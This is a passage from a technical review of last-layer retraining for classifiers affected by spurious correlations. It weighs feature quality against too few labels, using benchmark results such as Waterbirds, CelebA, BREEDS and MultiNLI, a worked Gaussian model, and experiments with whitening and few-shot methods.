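Kirichenko and colleagues also tested last-layer retraining with about 1.2 million labels. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, which researchers measure using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Refitting its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on the same altered images reached 81.4%. These percentages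 measure which cue a classifier uses, not how often it is wrong, but they show that a new last layer can change the balance between cues much less than new features can.

### What pretraining supplies

Source data can also be too few, or too unlike the pretraining data, to produce good features. Kirichenko and colleagues applied the standard DFR refit to three versions of the ResNet-50:

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
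|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the source data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on the source data only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Without pretraining, the refitted Waterbirds classifier had an average accuracy of only 62.6%, so it did poorly on more than its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to having only 4,795 training images, too few to learn good features from scratch. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and skipping pretraining there lowers accuracy by only about 3 points.

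On CelebA, skipping the source data causes the larger loss. General ImageNet features work fairly well for birds, which are among ImageNet's classes, but less well for hair colour. All three extractors supply 2,048 features and use the same labels for the refit, so the gaps of 15 points on CelebA and 39 points on Waterbirds are mostly due to the features.

Better pretraining can close much of the gap on CelebA. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied DFR to many image networks, with and without training on the source data. ConvNeXt XLarge, a larger and newer network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 classes, reached 88.3% without any training on CelebA faces. The best network trained on CelebA reached 92.2%.

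On Waterbirds, a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k scored 94.0% before training on the source data and 94.3% after. Izmailov and colleagues point out that many of the dataset's bird types are ImageNet-22k classes, and conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining. Much of the evidence for last-layer retraining comes from Waterbirds, so a practitioner whose images look nothing like ImageNet should expect less from it.

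General features work less well on text. On MultiNLI, refitting the last layer on BERT features gave a worst-group accuracy of 37.4% before BERT was trained on the source data, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. After that training, accuracy rose to 73.8%. With DeBERTa-Large, a stronger language model, the figures were 61.8% and 84.8%.

Izmailov and colleagues also trained BERT on MultiNLI from random weights. Retraining the last layer to predict the relation between the sentences then gave only 45.4% worst-group accuracy, while retraining it to detect negation words, the spurious feature, gave 94.9%. The smallest validation group has 613 examples, so each balanced fit used 3,678 examples for BERT's 768 features. The network's features let a linear classifier detect the spurious feature easily but recover little of the core feature.

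### Subtypes missing from the source data

In the BREEDS benchmarks, the target data contain subtypes that the network never saw, such as new breeds of dog. Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on the source subtypes, then refitted the last layer on the full training set of target subtypes. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per original class, so the refit used roughly 44,000 images on Living-17 and 167,000 on Entity-13, which has 13 broad classes with 20 subtypes each. The results for a ResNet-50 are average accuracies:

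| Task | Source | Target, original last layer | Target, refitted last layer | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |

Refitting recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the features carry over to new subtypes. But target accuracy remains 6 to 12 points below source accuracy. The target subtypes are probably not inherently much harder, because Santurkar and colleagues assigned subtypes to source and target at random. Networks trained entirely on the target data also did better than the refitted ones.

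Some of the remaining gap could still be estimation error. With 17 classes and 2,048 features, the last layer for Living-17 has about 35,000 parameters, or 1.3 images for each. But if too few labels were the main problem, one would expect a smaller gap on Entity-13, which has about 6 images per parameter, and its remaining gap is the largest of the four. The true gap may even be slightly larger than the table suggests, since Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate for the refit by its accuracy on the test data.

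Making the target subtypes less similar to the source subtypes caused a much larger initial drop in accuracy, but accuracy after refitting was about the same. A large drop before refitting is therefore a poor guide to the amount of representation error.

The source training method affects how much accuracy a refit can recover. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with altered textures, its refitted accuracy on Living-17 was 72.7%, compared with 83.4% after standard training. Adversarial training, which adds small worst-case perturbations to the training images, raised the refitted accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Non-living-26 from 76.6% to 78.8%, but it did not help a ResNet-18, and neither method closed the gap.

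### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Representation error would matter most in medical images, but the evidence there is less clear. Le and colleagues tested DFR on classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions appear beside a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches onto 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. They then refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 on a balanced validation set of 240 images.

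| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and they report that its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But after the refit, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

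The evidence that the classifier still relies on patches comes from activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. For some benign lesions, the map still highlighted the patch after refitting, although less strongly than before. Some individual features responded only to the patch, and DFR gave these a weight of zero. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these.

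Mixed features alone do not prove a representation error. If one feature equals lesion plus patch and another equals patch alone, a linear classifier can subtract the second from the first to isolate the lesion. The switching features are a more serious problem because they contain little information about the lesion when a patch is present, though other features may supply it. Le and colleagues leave open whether the features or logistic regression cause the failure, and caution that activation maps may be inaccurate.

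ERM was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without patches, and DFR was 13 points more accurate on those with patches. A classifier that treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion should do worse on malignant lesions with patches. One explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones. The kind of patch would then predict the label in the balanced data, and DFR could have learned a new shortcut. With only 60 images per group and 2,048 features, estimation error could also explain much of the remaining failure.

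Izmailov and colleagues studied classifiers that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, where the spurious feature is a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. They measured the probability that the classifier scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, and took the lower of the values for patients with and without a drain. Refitting the last layer raised this lower value only from 68.8% to 71.6%. Of the 11,218 validation images, only 204 show sick patients without a drain and none show healthy patients with one, so the refit could not be balanced across groups. The network may represent the core feature poorly, but these data are not enough to establish that.

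A more recent comparison has the same limitation. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared DFR and Group DRO with methods that correct a network using explanations of its predictions. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited images to the training data to break the spurious correlation. But they deliberately kept data scarce and minority examples rare, even in the validation set, so DFR could have fallen behind because of poor features, too few labels or unreliable tuning.

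### The case that ordinary training learns enough

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue instead that features are rarely the main problem. They studied networks trained on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and tested on a new one. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the source domains, froze it, and fitted a new last layer on data from all the domains, including the target. For comparison, they trained an entire network on the same data.

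The new last layer beat the best existing methods, which had no access to the target domain, by around 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to the network fully trained on all domains, though it trailed by about 5 points on a few of them. The same procedure did not ensure good performance with features that were only pretrained, so training on the source domains had helped. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features and that the bottleneck is finding a robust linear classifier.

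The comparison does not vary the number of target labels, so it does not support their second inference, that retraining the last layer on a small amount of target data will give excellent performance. It shows that the representation error is often small, but a small sample could still leave a large estimation error.

Izmailov and colleagues make a related argument by comparing features from ERM with features from Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the last layer. Each Group DRO network is the checkpoint with the best validation score. The satellite dataset, FMOW, has 62 types of building or land use, and its groups are regions of the world.

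| Dataset | ERM, before / after | Group DRO, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% / 91.1% | 90.7% / 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% / 89.4% | 90.6% / 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% / 41.6% | 33.1% / 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% / 72.6% | 73.5% / 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% / 78.8% | 80.4% / 77.3% |

Group DRO's large advantage on most of these datasets nearly disappears after refitting, so its benefit seems to come mainly from better weights in the last layer. This is good evidence that group labels do little to help train the earlier layers of these networks.

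ERM features can match Group DRO features and still not be good enough. On FMOW, both scored about 42%, while a ConvNeXt Small reached 50.6% after ERM and a refit. On MultiNLI, both scored about 73%, while DeBERTa-Large scored 84.8%. Changing the network and its pretraining made much more difference than changing the training method.

The optimistic results and the failures mostly come from different conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues used pretrained networks and several source domains, so a shortcut that worked in one domain might not have worked in the others. The Dominoes network had no pretraining and a shortcut that never failed, and even then the refit failed only on the hardest core feature, the vehicles. Pretraining can make up for missing minority examples, as it did for the Waterbirds network. BREEDS falls in between, because its networks learned useful features for each broad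 class but could not learn what distinguishes the new subtypes.

Accuracy on the source data gives a partial warning of these failures. Izmailov and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between average accuracy before refitting and worst-group accuracy after refitting, across 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on FMOW. The relationship did not hold on the chest X-rays. Source accuracy would also be no help when a shortcut perfectly predicts the source labels, since a network can then classify the source data correctly without learning the core feature.

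## Why a handful of examples is too few to fit the last layer

A last layer can perform poorly even on excellent features if there are too few labeled examples to find good weights. The reasons are easiest to see in a small mathematical model, where the best classifier is obvious and we can calculate the loss from a small sample in a few lines.

### A model of the target data

Xue and colleagues use a model that appears, with small variations, in much of the theory of spurious correlations. Each example has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$. For Waterbirds, $y=+1$ means a waterbird and $a=+1$ means a water background. The last-layer features are

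$$z=(z_c,\;z_s,\;\xi),\qquad z_c\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_c^2),\qquad z_s=a,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\tfrac{s^2}{q}I_q\Big).$$

The core coordinate $z_c$ follows the bird, with some error. The spurious coordinate $z_s$ follows the background exactly, which makes it easier to learn. The $q$ coordinates of $\xi$ are noise representing everything else that varies between images, such as pose and lighting, and their variances add up to $s^2$.

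In the source data, $a$ usually equals $y$, but in the target it is independent of $y$, so the four groups are equally common and the best linear classifier uses only $z_c$. If the core variance $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.25, this classifier is correct whenever a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 is positive, which happens 97.7% of the time. The representation error is therefore 2.3%, and any error beyond that is estimation error.

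### Memorising the noise

A few-shot sample usually has far fewer examples than the last layer has features. In that case the feature vectors $z_i$ are almost certainly linearly independent, so some weight vector $w$ satisfies $w^\top z_i=y_i$ for every example, even if the labels $y_i$ are assigned at random. Perfect accuracy on the labelled examples is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found the core feature.

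Xue and colleagues explain that such a classifier can instead use the noise in each example to identify it. Independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so each example's noise is practically unique. With $q=2{,}000$ noise coordinates and $s=10$, each noise vector has a squared length of about 100, while the inner product of two different ones is typically only about $s^2/\sqrt q\approx 2.2$.

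The simplest classifier that learns from the sample averages the feature vectors after multiplying each by its label:

$$w=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m y_i z_i .$$

This is also the direction of the first gradient step in logistic regression when the weights start at zero. Write $w_\xi$ for the part of $w$ on the noise coordinates. When this classifier scores one of its own training examples, the noise contributes

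$$y_i\,w_\xi^\top\xi_i=\frac{\|\xi_i\|^2}{m}+\frac1m\sum_{j\ne i}y_iy_j\,\xi_j^\top\xi_i\;\approx\;\frac{s^2}{m}$$

towards the correct label. With four examples that is about 25, compared with about 1 from the core coordinate. Random labels would leave the 25 unchanged, so the classifier would fit them just as well. With 400 examples the noise contributes only 0.25, and the classifier can no longer get most of its score from memorised noise.

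Memorised noise doesn't help classify a new image, whose noise is different, and it does harm because the weights on the noise coordinates add a random amount to every new score. In simulations by Xue and colleagues, a classifier trained only on the few target examples put too much weight on the noise, while one trained only on source data put most of its weight on the spurious feature. This trade-off motivated their method of mixing source and target features. Chen and colleagues derive a compatible theoretical result, in which the bound on variance grows with the square root of the number of directions divided by the number of target examples.

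### Chance correlation between label and background

Even without any noise, a small sample can mislead. The averaging classifier gives the background the weight

$$r=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_iy_i ,$$

which is the average of $a\cdot y$ over the sample. In the target as a whole this average is zero. In a sample of four it is rarely zero, because each product $a_iy_i$ is a fair coin toss:

| Birds on a matching background | $r$ | Probability |
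|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 1 of 4 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 of 4 | −1 | 6.25% |

$|r|$ is at least 0.5 in 62.5% of samples of four examples, but in only about 7.7% of samples of 16. With $m$ examples, the typical size of $r$ is $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

$r$ can be positive or negative. If most birds in the sample happen to be on the wrong background, the classifier learns the reverse shortcut and does worse on the two groups that were common in the source data.

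A group-balanced sample makes $r$ exactly zero, but only for the labeled attribute. Real images have many others. Suppose ten of these are unrelated to the label and to each other, and each is present in half the images. The chance that at least one perfectly separates the two classes in a sample of four is $1-(7/8)^{10}$, or 74%. In a sample of 16, it is about 0.03%.

### A worked example

Noise and chance correlation can now go into one calculation. Keep the averaging classifier, $q=2{,}000$ and $s=10$. Its weights have three parts:

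- The core weight averages 1. It varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for $m=4$, but the calculation holds it at 1 for simplicity.
- The spurious weight is $r$.
- The noise weights have a squared length of about $s^2/m$.

For a new example, multiply the score by the label, so that a positive result means a correct prediction. The core coordinate contributes 1 on average, with variance 0.25. The background adds $r$ if it matches the bird and subtracts $r$ if it does not. The noise contributes zero on average, with a variance equal to the squared length of the noise weights times the variance of each noise coordinate:

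$$\frac{s^2}{m}\cdot\frac{s^2}{q}=\frac{s^4}{qm}.$$

The accuracy is then the probability that a normal variable with this mean and variance is positive:

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1\pm r}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+s^4/(qm)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the plus sign applies to matching backgrounds and the minus sign to mismatched ones.

Suppose the sample has four examples, three of them on a matching background, so $r=0.5$.

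1. The noise variance is $10{,}000/(2{,}000\times4)=1.25$.
2. Adding the core variance gives $1.25+0.25=1.5$, a standard deviation of 1.22.
3. In the minority groups the mean is $1-0.5=0.5$. This is 0.41 standard deviations above zero, so accuracy is 66%.
4. In the majority groups the mean is $1+0.5=1.5$. This is 1.22 standard deviations above zero, so accuracy is 89%.

With 400 examples, the noise variance is 0.0125, the total variance is 0.2625 and the standard deviation is 0.51. If $r$ is near zero, the mean of 1 is 1.95 standard deviations above zero, so accuracy is about 97% in every group.

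The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes. The second and third columns use the typical chance correlation, $r=1/\sqrt m$, and the last column assumes the sample's groups are exactly equal in size.

| Examples | Mismatched background | Matching background | Group-balanced sample, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 89% | 79% |
| 16 | 84% | 95% | 91% |
| 64 | 94% | 98% | 96% |
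| 400 | 97% | 98% | 97% |

The first row also shows the effect of each source of error. Accuracy is 79% with the noise alone, and would be 84% in the minority groups with the chance correlation alone. Together they reduce minority-group accuracy to 66%, and almost all of that 34% error is estimation error.

With four examples, worst-group accuracy depends heavily on which ones are drawn. Of all such samples, 37.5% have $r=0$ and a worst-group accuracy of 79%. Half have $r=\pm0.5$ and a worst-group accuracy of 66%. The remaining 12.5% have $r=\pm1$, so the background cancels the bird in two of the groups and accuracy there is 50%. A comparison of few-shot methods on a single draw of labels could easily reflect the draw more than the methods.

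### Groups missing from the sample

With $k$ random examples per class, each class includes both backgrounds with probability $1-2^{1-k}$, so the chance of seeing all four groups is

$$\big(1-2^{\,1-k}\big)^2 .$$

This is 1/4 for two examples per class, about 77% for four and about 98% for eight.

In the model above, a missing group is an extreme case of chance correlation, and retraining can still work without one group. If the sample includes landbirds on water but no waterbirds on land, a rule that uses only the background still misclassifies some of the labelled landbirds. However, the model assumes that bird and background contribute separately to the features. Le and colleagues found skin-lesion features that violate this assumption by switching from the lesion to the coloured patch. When features interact like this, the other three groups may provide little information about the missing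 one.

A missing group also rules out the standard remedy, because DFR's balanced subset is then empty. With four random examples per class, at least one group is missing in 23% of samples. In another 62.5%, the smallest group has one example, so balancing discards half of the eight labels. Only 14% of samples are already balanced. Weighting the examples instead of discarding them avoids some of this loss, but it cannot make up for a missing group.

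These probabilities are for a balanced target. A small sample from a natural target is more likely to miss the rare groups. In the CelebA validation set, 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men, about 6%. A random sample of 16 blond people has no men 37% of the time, and a sample must have 49 blond people for a 95% chance of including at least one man.

Refitting the last layer on data that lacks a group can be worse than leaving it unchanged. LaBonte and colleagues found this when they used Waterbirds samples with no minority examples. Those samples were not especially small, so the harm came from their group composition.

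### Which perfect fit the training picks

When many linear classifiers fit the labels perfectly, the training procedure determines which one is chosen. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty on the squared weights yields the maximum-margin classifier, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this classifier favours directions in which the features vary a lot.

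Their derivation starts from the definition. With centred features, the maximum-margin classifier solves

$$\min_w\;\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top z_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

The next step is to change coordinates. Let $\hat\Sigma=U\hat\Lambda U^\top$ be the covariance matrix of the features, where the columns of $U$ are its principal directions and the diagonal of $\hat\Lambda$ holds the variances $\hat\lambda_1,\hat\lambda_2,\dots$ along them. Leave out any direction with zero variance, and define

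$$\tilde z_i=\hat\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top z_i,\qquad v=\hat\Lambda^{1/2}U^\top w .$$

The new features $\tilde z_i$ have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and statisticians call this transformation whitening. The scores do not change, because $w^\top z_i=v^\top\tilde z_i$. But the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\hat\lambda_k}.$$

Here $v_k$ measures how much the classifier relies on direction $k$, on a scale where all directions have the same spread. Relying on a direction adds less to the weight norm when its variance $\hat\lambda_k$ is large. If the background varies more than the bird in feature space, the maximum-margin classifier can get the same score from the background with a smaller weight norm.

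Numbers from the simulations of Holstege and colleagues make this concrete. They scale the spurious coordinate up by a factor of 5 and use noise with a total variance of 400, so each noise vector has a length of about 20. To give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction, a classifier could use:

- **The bird.** This takes a weight of about 1, at a cost (squared weight) of 1.
- **The background, with noise for the exceptions.** The background takes a weight of 0.2, at a cost of 0.04. On a mismatched example the background gives −1, so the noise must add 2. This takes a weight of 0.1 along that example's noise vector and costs 0.01.
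- **Noise only.** Each example takes a weight of 0.05 along its own noise vector, at a cost of 0.0025.

With 1,000 examples, about 100 of them mismatched, a classifier that uses the background and fits the exceptions with noise has a squared weight norm of $0.04+1.00=1.04$, about the same as one that uses only the bird. A mixture has a much smaller norm than either. Suppose the bird and the background each supply half of the score. The bird's weight of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the squared norm, and the background's weight of 0.1 contributes 0.01. Matching examples then score 1 without the noise. On a mismatched example the bird and the background cancel, so the noise must add 1. This contributes 0.0025 per example, or 0.25 for all 100, and the total is 0.51. Overlaps between the noise vectors increase the noise's contribution, but even if it doubled, the total would be 0.76. The maximum-margin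 classifier therefore relies on the background as well as the bird. Without the factor of 5, the background would need a weight of 0.5 and the mixture's squared norm would be 0.75, so about half of the reduction relative to the bird alone comes from the background's larger scale.

With four examples, the penalty for using noise is only 0.01, by far the lowest of the options. In very small samples, the maximum-margin classifier therefore mostly memorises the examples and ends up almost identical to the averaging classifier. In the worked example, which also has four examples but has smaller noise and a background at its normal scale, the maximum-margin classifier gives the background about 0.49 times the weight of the bird, compared with 0.5 for averaging.

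It is less certain how closely real refits follow this theory, because gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution very slowly. Hill and colleagues observed this in their own refits and cite a worst-case bound under which the distance to that solution after $t$ steps shrinks only as $\log\log t/\log t$. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps lowers that expression by just 14%. So with several hundred examples, a refit generally moves toward the maximum-margin solution without reaching it. With four examples, however, slow convergence offers little protection, because the first gradient step already points in almost the same direction as the final solution.

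A stronger penalty does not remove the preference either. Holstege and colleagues show that a fixed penalty $\tau\|w\|^2$ becomes $\tau\sum_k v_k^2/\hat\lambda_k$ in the new coordinates, so it also penalizes low-variance directions more heavily.

### Testing the explanation by whitening

If unequal variances cause the problem, whitening the features before the fit should help. The penalty is then $\|v\|^2$, which weights all directions equally. Holstege and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 simulated examples in which the spurious attribute matched the label 90% of the time. Worst-group accuracy after whitening was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. With more noise coordinates than examples, accuracy was still far higher than without whitening.

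They also prove what the whitened maximum-margin classifier converges to when the noise coordinates outnumber the examples and both grow large. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the core coordinate and of the spurious coordinate before scaling, let $\rho$ be the average of $a\cdot y$ in the training data, and let $\gamma$ be the factor that scales the spurious coordinate. The two weights approach

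$$w_c\to\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2},\qquad \gamma\,w_s\to\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}.$$

The background contributes $\gamma w_s$ to the score, and this product no longer depends on $\gamma$. With the simulation's values, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\rho=0.8$, the bird contributes 0.97 and the background 0.02.

On real data, they trained networks on each benchmark and then fitted a new last layer on the same training data, weighting each class equally and using no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with the same fit without whitening. It also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

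Holstege and colleagues measured how much each classifier relied on high-variance directions, and found that whitening reduced this reliance on all three datasets. But on MultiNLI, the less variable features were no more robust. They suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature in this sense, and that the task may need them. Whitening helps only when the high-variance directions are spurious, and it can hurt when they carry the core feature.

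On Waterbirds, standardising, which leaves the correlations between features in place, also reduced the reliance on high-variance directions. Yet worst-group accuracy was 23.6 points lower with standardising than with whitening, which means that standardising did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Reducing the reliance on high-variance directions is evidently not enough on its own, because it also matters which directions the classifier relies on instead.

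None of this was a few-shot test. The Waterbirds fit used all 4,795 training images, more than two per feature. The DFR experiment comes closer to one. Its version of Waterbirds has only 13 waterbirds on land in the validation set, so each group-balanced fit had at most 52 images, and whitening still improved worst-group accuracy. But DFR averaged ten such fits, and the penalty was chosen by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled half of the validation set.

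The covariance matrix is very hard to estimate from a handful of examples. Four examples vary in at most three directions once their mean is subtracted, so they give no estimate of the variance in the other 2,000 or so. Whitening also divides by the square root of the estimated variance, so it can amplify pure noise in directions where the sample happens to vary very little. Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances to limit this.

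In the worked example, whitening with the covariance of the four examples would change nothing. The proof by Holstege and colleagues implies that, with balanced labels and more noise coordinates than examples, the whitened classifier scores every training example at exactly +1 or −1, matching its label, with the smallest weights that can do so. The ordinary maximum-margin classifier already does this when noise dominates. A better covariance estimate would have to come from other data, such as the source data or unlabelled target images, which can be used because whitening needs no labels. Holstege and colleagues did not test this with only a few labelled examples.

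### Why about 500 examples were enough on Waterbirds

Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with DFR, although each fit used only 532 images for 2,048 features, or nearly four features per image. Having more features than examples is therefore not enough to make last-layer retraining fail. The L1 penalty explains part of this result. The group-balanced sample also helps, since it has no missing groups and no correlation between bird and background. The remaining sources of estimation error are noise and the choice among last layers that fit the examples perfectly.

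In the worked example, the noise variance is $s^4/(qm)$, so the total variance $s^2$ matters at least as much as the number of noise coordinates $q$ and the number of examples $m$. Reducing $s$ from 10 to 3, with 2,000 noise coordinates and four examples, lowers the noise variance from 1.25 to about 0.01. With one example from each group, accuracy then rises from 79% to 97.5%, almost the best possible, even though there are still about 500 features per example. With $r=0.5$, accuracy in the minority groups is still only 84%, because reducing the noise does not reduce the chance correlation.

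Real networks may be closer to the low-noise case than one would expect from their number of features. Stromberg and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA and found that three directions accounted for 99% of the variance in its last-layer features. Two directions were enough in a network that separated aeroplanes from trucks. Their heavier weight for the rare class is based on these "effective" dimensions. In the aeroplane task, a sample of 20 had only one or two aeroplanes. Results varied a lot between samples, but the heavier weight still gave a more balanced classifier.

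Nor does the error always rise as features are added. For two equally common classes and a squared loss, the formula of Stromberg and colleagues gives an error of

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^2\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{\delta+\mu^2}}\right),\qquad \delta=\frac{d}{n}<1,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of examples, $\mu$ the distance of each class mean from the midpoint in standard deviations, and $Q(x)=1-\Phi(x)$. For $\mu=2$, the error is 2.3% with unlimited data, 9.1% at half a feature per example and 28% at 0.9. It approaches 50% as the two numbers become equal.

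Performance can improve again as the number of features grows past the number of examples. In simulations by Holstege and colleagues, whitening with the uncorrected covariance did badly when there were about as many noise coordinates as examples, and better when there were fewer or more. When the numbers are nearly equal, the fit puts very large weights on a few noise directions. With many more features than examples, it can spread smaller weights over many directions, which distorts the scores of new examples less.

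A small effective dimension limits how much noise the last layer can memorise, but three directions can hold 99% of the variance without holding the core feature. After training on source data in which bird and background nearly always agree, the strongest directions may well combine the two. The last layer would then have to learn from a few target examples to separate them using much weaker directions, which need large weights that a penalty on the squared weights discourages.

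## How accuracy falls as target labels run out

In the worked example, a last layer fitted on four labels has an accuracy of about 77% on a balanced target, averaged over possible samples, while the best linear classifier reaches 97.7%. Accuracy with real features could be higher or lower, and two sets of experiments from 2023 measured how much small samples reduce it. Chen and colleagues proposed Pro², and Xue and colleagues proposed MixPro. Both methods also use source data, and both groups used plain last-layer retraining as a baseline.

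| | Chen and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Waterbirds, CelebA, four-way collages, Camelyon17, Living-17, FMOW | Waterbirds, UrbanCars, bFFHQ, Camelyon17, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita |
| Target labels per class | 2, 8, 32 or 128 (1, 2 or 5 on Living-17 and FMOW) | 2, 4, 8 or 16 (at most 8 on Terra Incognita) |
| Frozen network | CLIP ViT-L/16, with no training on the source data | ViT-L/16, with no training on the source data; ResNet-50, trained on the source data |
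| Runs | 10 | 5 |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions, and a ViT, or vision transformer, is a newer type of image network than a ResNet. Each four-way collage combines four small pictures that all predict the label in the source data, but only one of them does in the target data. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object are spurious features. In bFFHQ, a set of face photographs, the label is young or old and the spurious feature is gender. The last four datasets in the right-hand column test models on new domains, such as sketches after training on photographs, art and cartoons, so they go beyond subpopulation shift.

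Both papers call the baseline DFR, but it is simpler than the procedure of Kirichenko and colleagues. It uses target samples balanced by class but not by group, penalizes the squared weights, and does not average over ten balanced subsets. Both teams tuned the learning rate and penalty on a large labelled target set, so someone with only a handful of labels would probably get lower accuracy.

### Living-17 and FMOW

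The clearest numbers come from the two datasets with many classes, Living-17 and FMOW. The Living-17 target contains new subtypes of 17 kinds of animal. FMOW is a satellite dataset with 62 classes, and its target is images of Africa.

| Labels per class | Living-17 accuracy | Living-17 shortfall | FMOW accuracy | FMOW shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | at least 12.1 points | 17.5% | at least 19.7 points |
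| 2 | 95.0% | at least 4.2 points | 24.0% | at least 13.2 points |
| 5 | 98.8% | at least 0.4 points | 35.1% | at least 2.1 points |

The estimation error of plain retraining is at least as large as its shortfall in accuracy relative to Pro². Pro² also produces a linear classifier on the same CLIP features, so the best linear classifier must be at least as accurate as Pro²'s. With five labels per class, Pro² reached 99.2% on Living-17 and 37.2% on FMOW. On FMOW the true error is probably much larger than the shortfall, because accuracy was still climbing steeply between two and five labels.

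In Living-17, each animal class has two subtypes in the target, so a sample of one image per class always lacks one subtype of every class. Two random images per class include both subtypes only about half the time, yet accuracy was already 95%. CLIP's features evidently place the subtypes of a class close together.

CLIP features also make up for having far fewer labels. With 17 images, they gave slightly higher accuracy than the 86.0% Santurkar and colleagues reached with ResNet-50 features and roughly 44,000 target images. However, CLIP's training images very likely included many of the target subtypes that are missing from the source data, so this is a much easier test than the one Santurkar and colleagues designed.

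Chen and colleagues report that Pro² beats earlier methods by 5 to 15 points when target data is limited. On these two datasets it beat plain retraining by only 0.4 to 4.7 points, so the larger gains must come from the other four datasets.

### Balanced, minority-only and spurious targets

Chen and colleagues found that plain retraining was less accurate than Pro² on three kinds of target from Waterbirds and CelebA: balanced, minority-only and "spurious", which keeps only examples where the shortcut works. The gap was clearest with few labels. Xue and colleagues tested balanced and minority-only targets on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and bFFHQ. MixPro did best on each dataset, and its lead over plain retraining was most noticeable at two labels per class. Across all eight datasets in their study, MixPro led the competing methods by an average of 4.3 points at two labels per class and 3.9 at four.

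Plain retraining on CLIP features does not use the source data. The network never trained on them, and the new layer learns only from target labels. A more severe shift can therefore lower accuracy only by making the target task itself harder, so plain retraining need not do worst on the minority-only target, even though that target differs most from the source data. This is consistent with the theory of Chen and colleagues, whose bound on variance does not depend on the shift.

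A minority-only target can be easier than a balanced one. Every landbird in it is on water and every waterbird is on land, so the background still predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse. In the worked example with four labels, the retrained layer learns this reverse shortcut and reaches 95% accuracy on a minority-only target, compared with 77% on a balanced one. High accuracy on minority examples alone is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the core feature. A balanced target is a better test because its backgrounds don't predict the labels.

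The severity of the shift matters more for methods that carry over information from the source data. Xue and colleagues found that Pro² did worse than the other methods on minority-only targets. Severity can also affect plain retraining indirectly, if the network was trained on the source data and this made its features worse.

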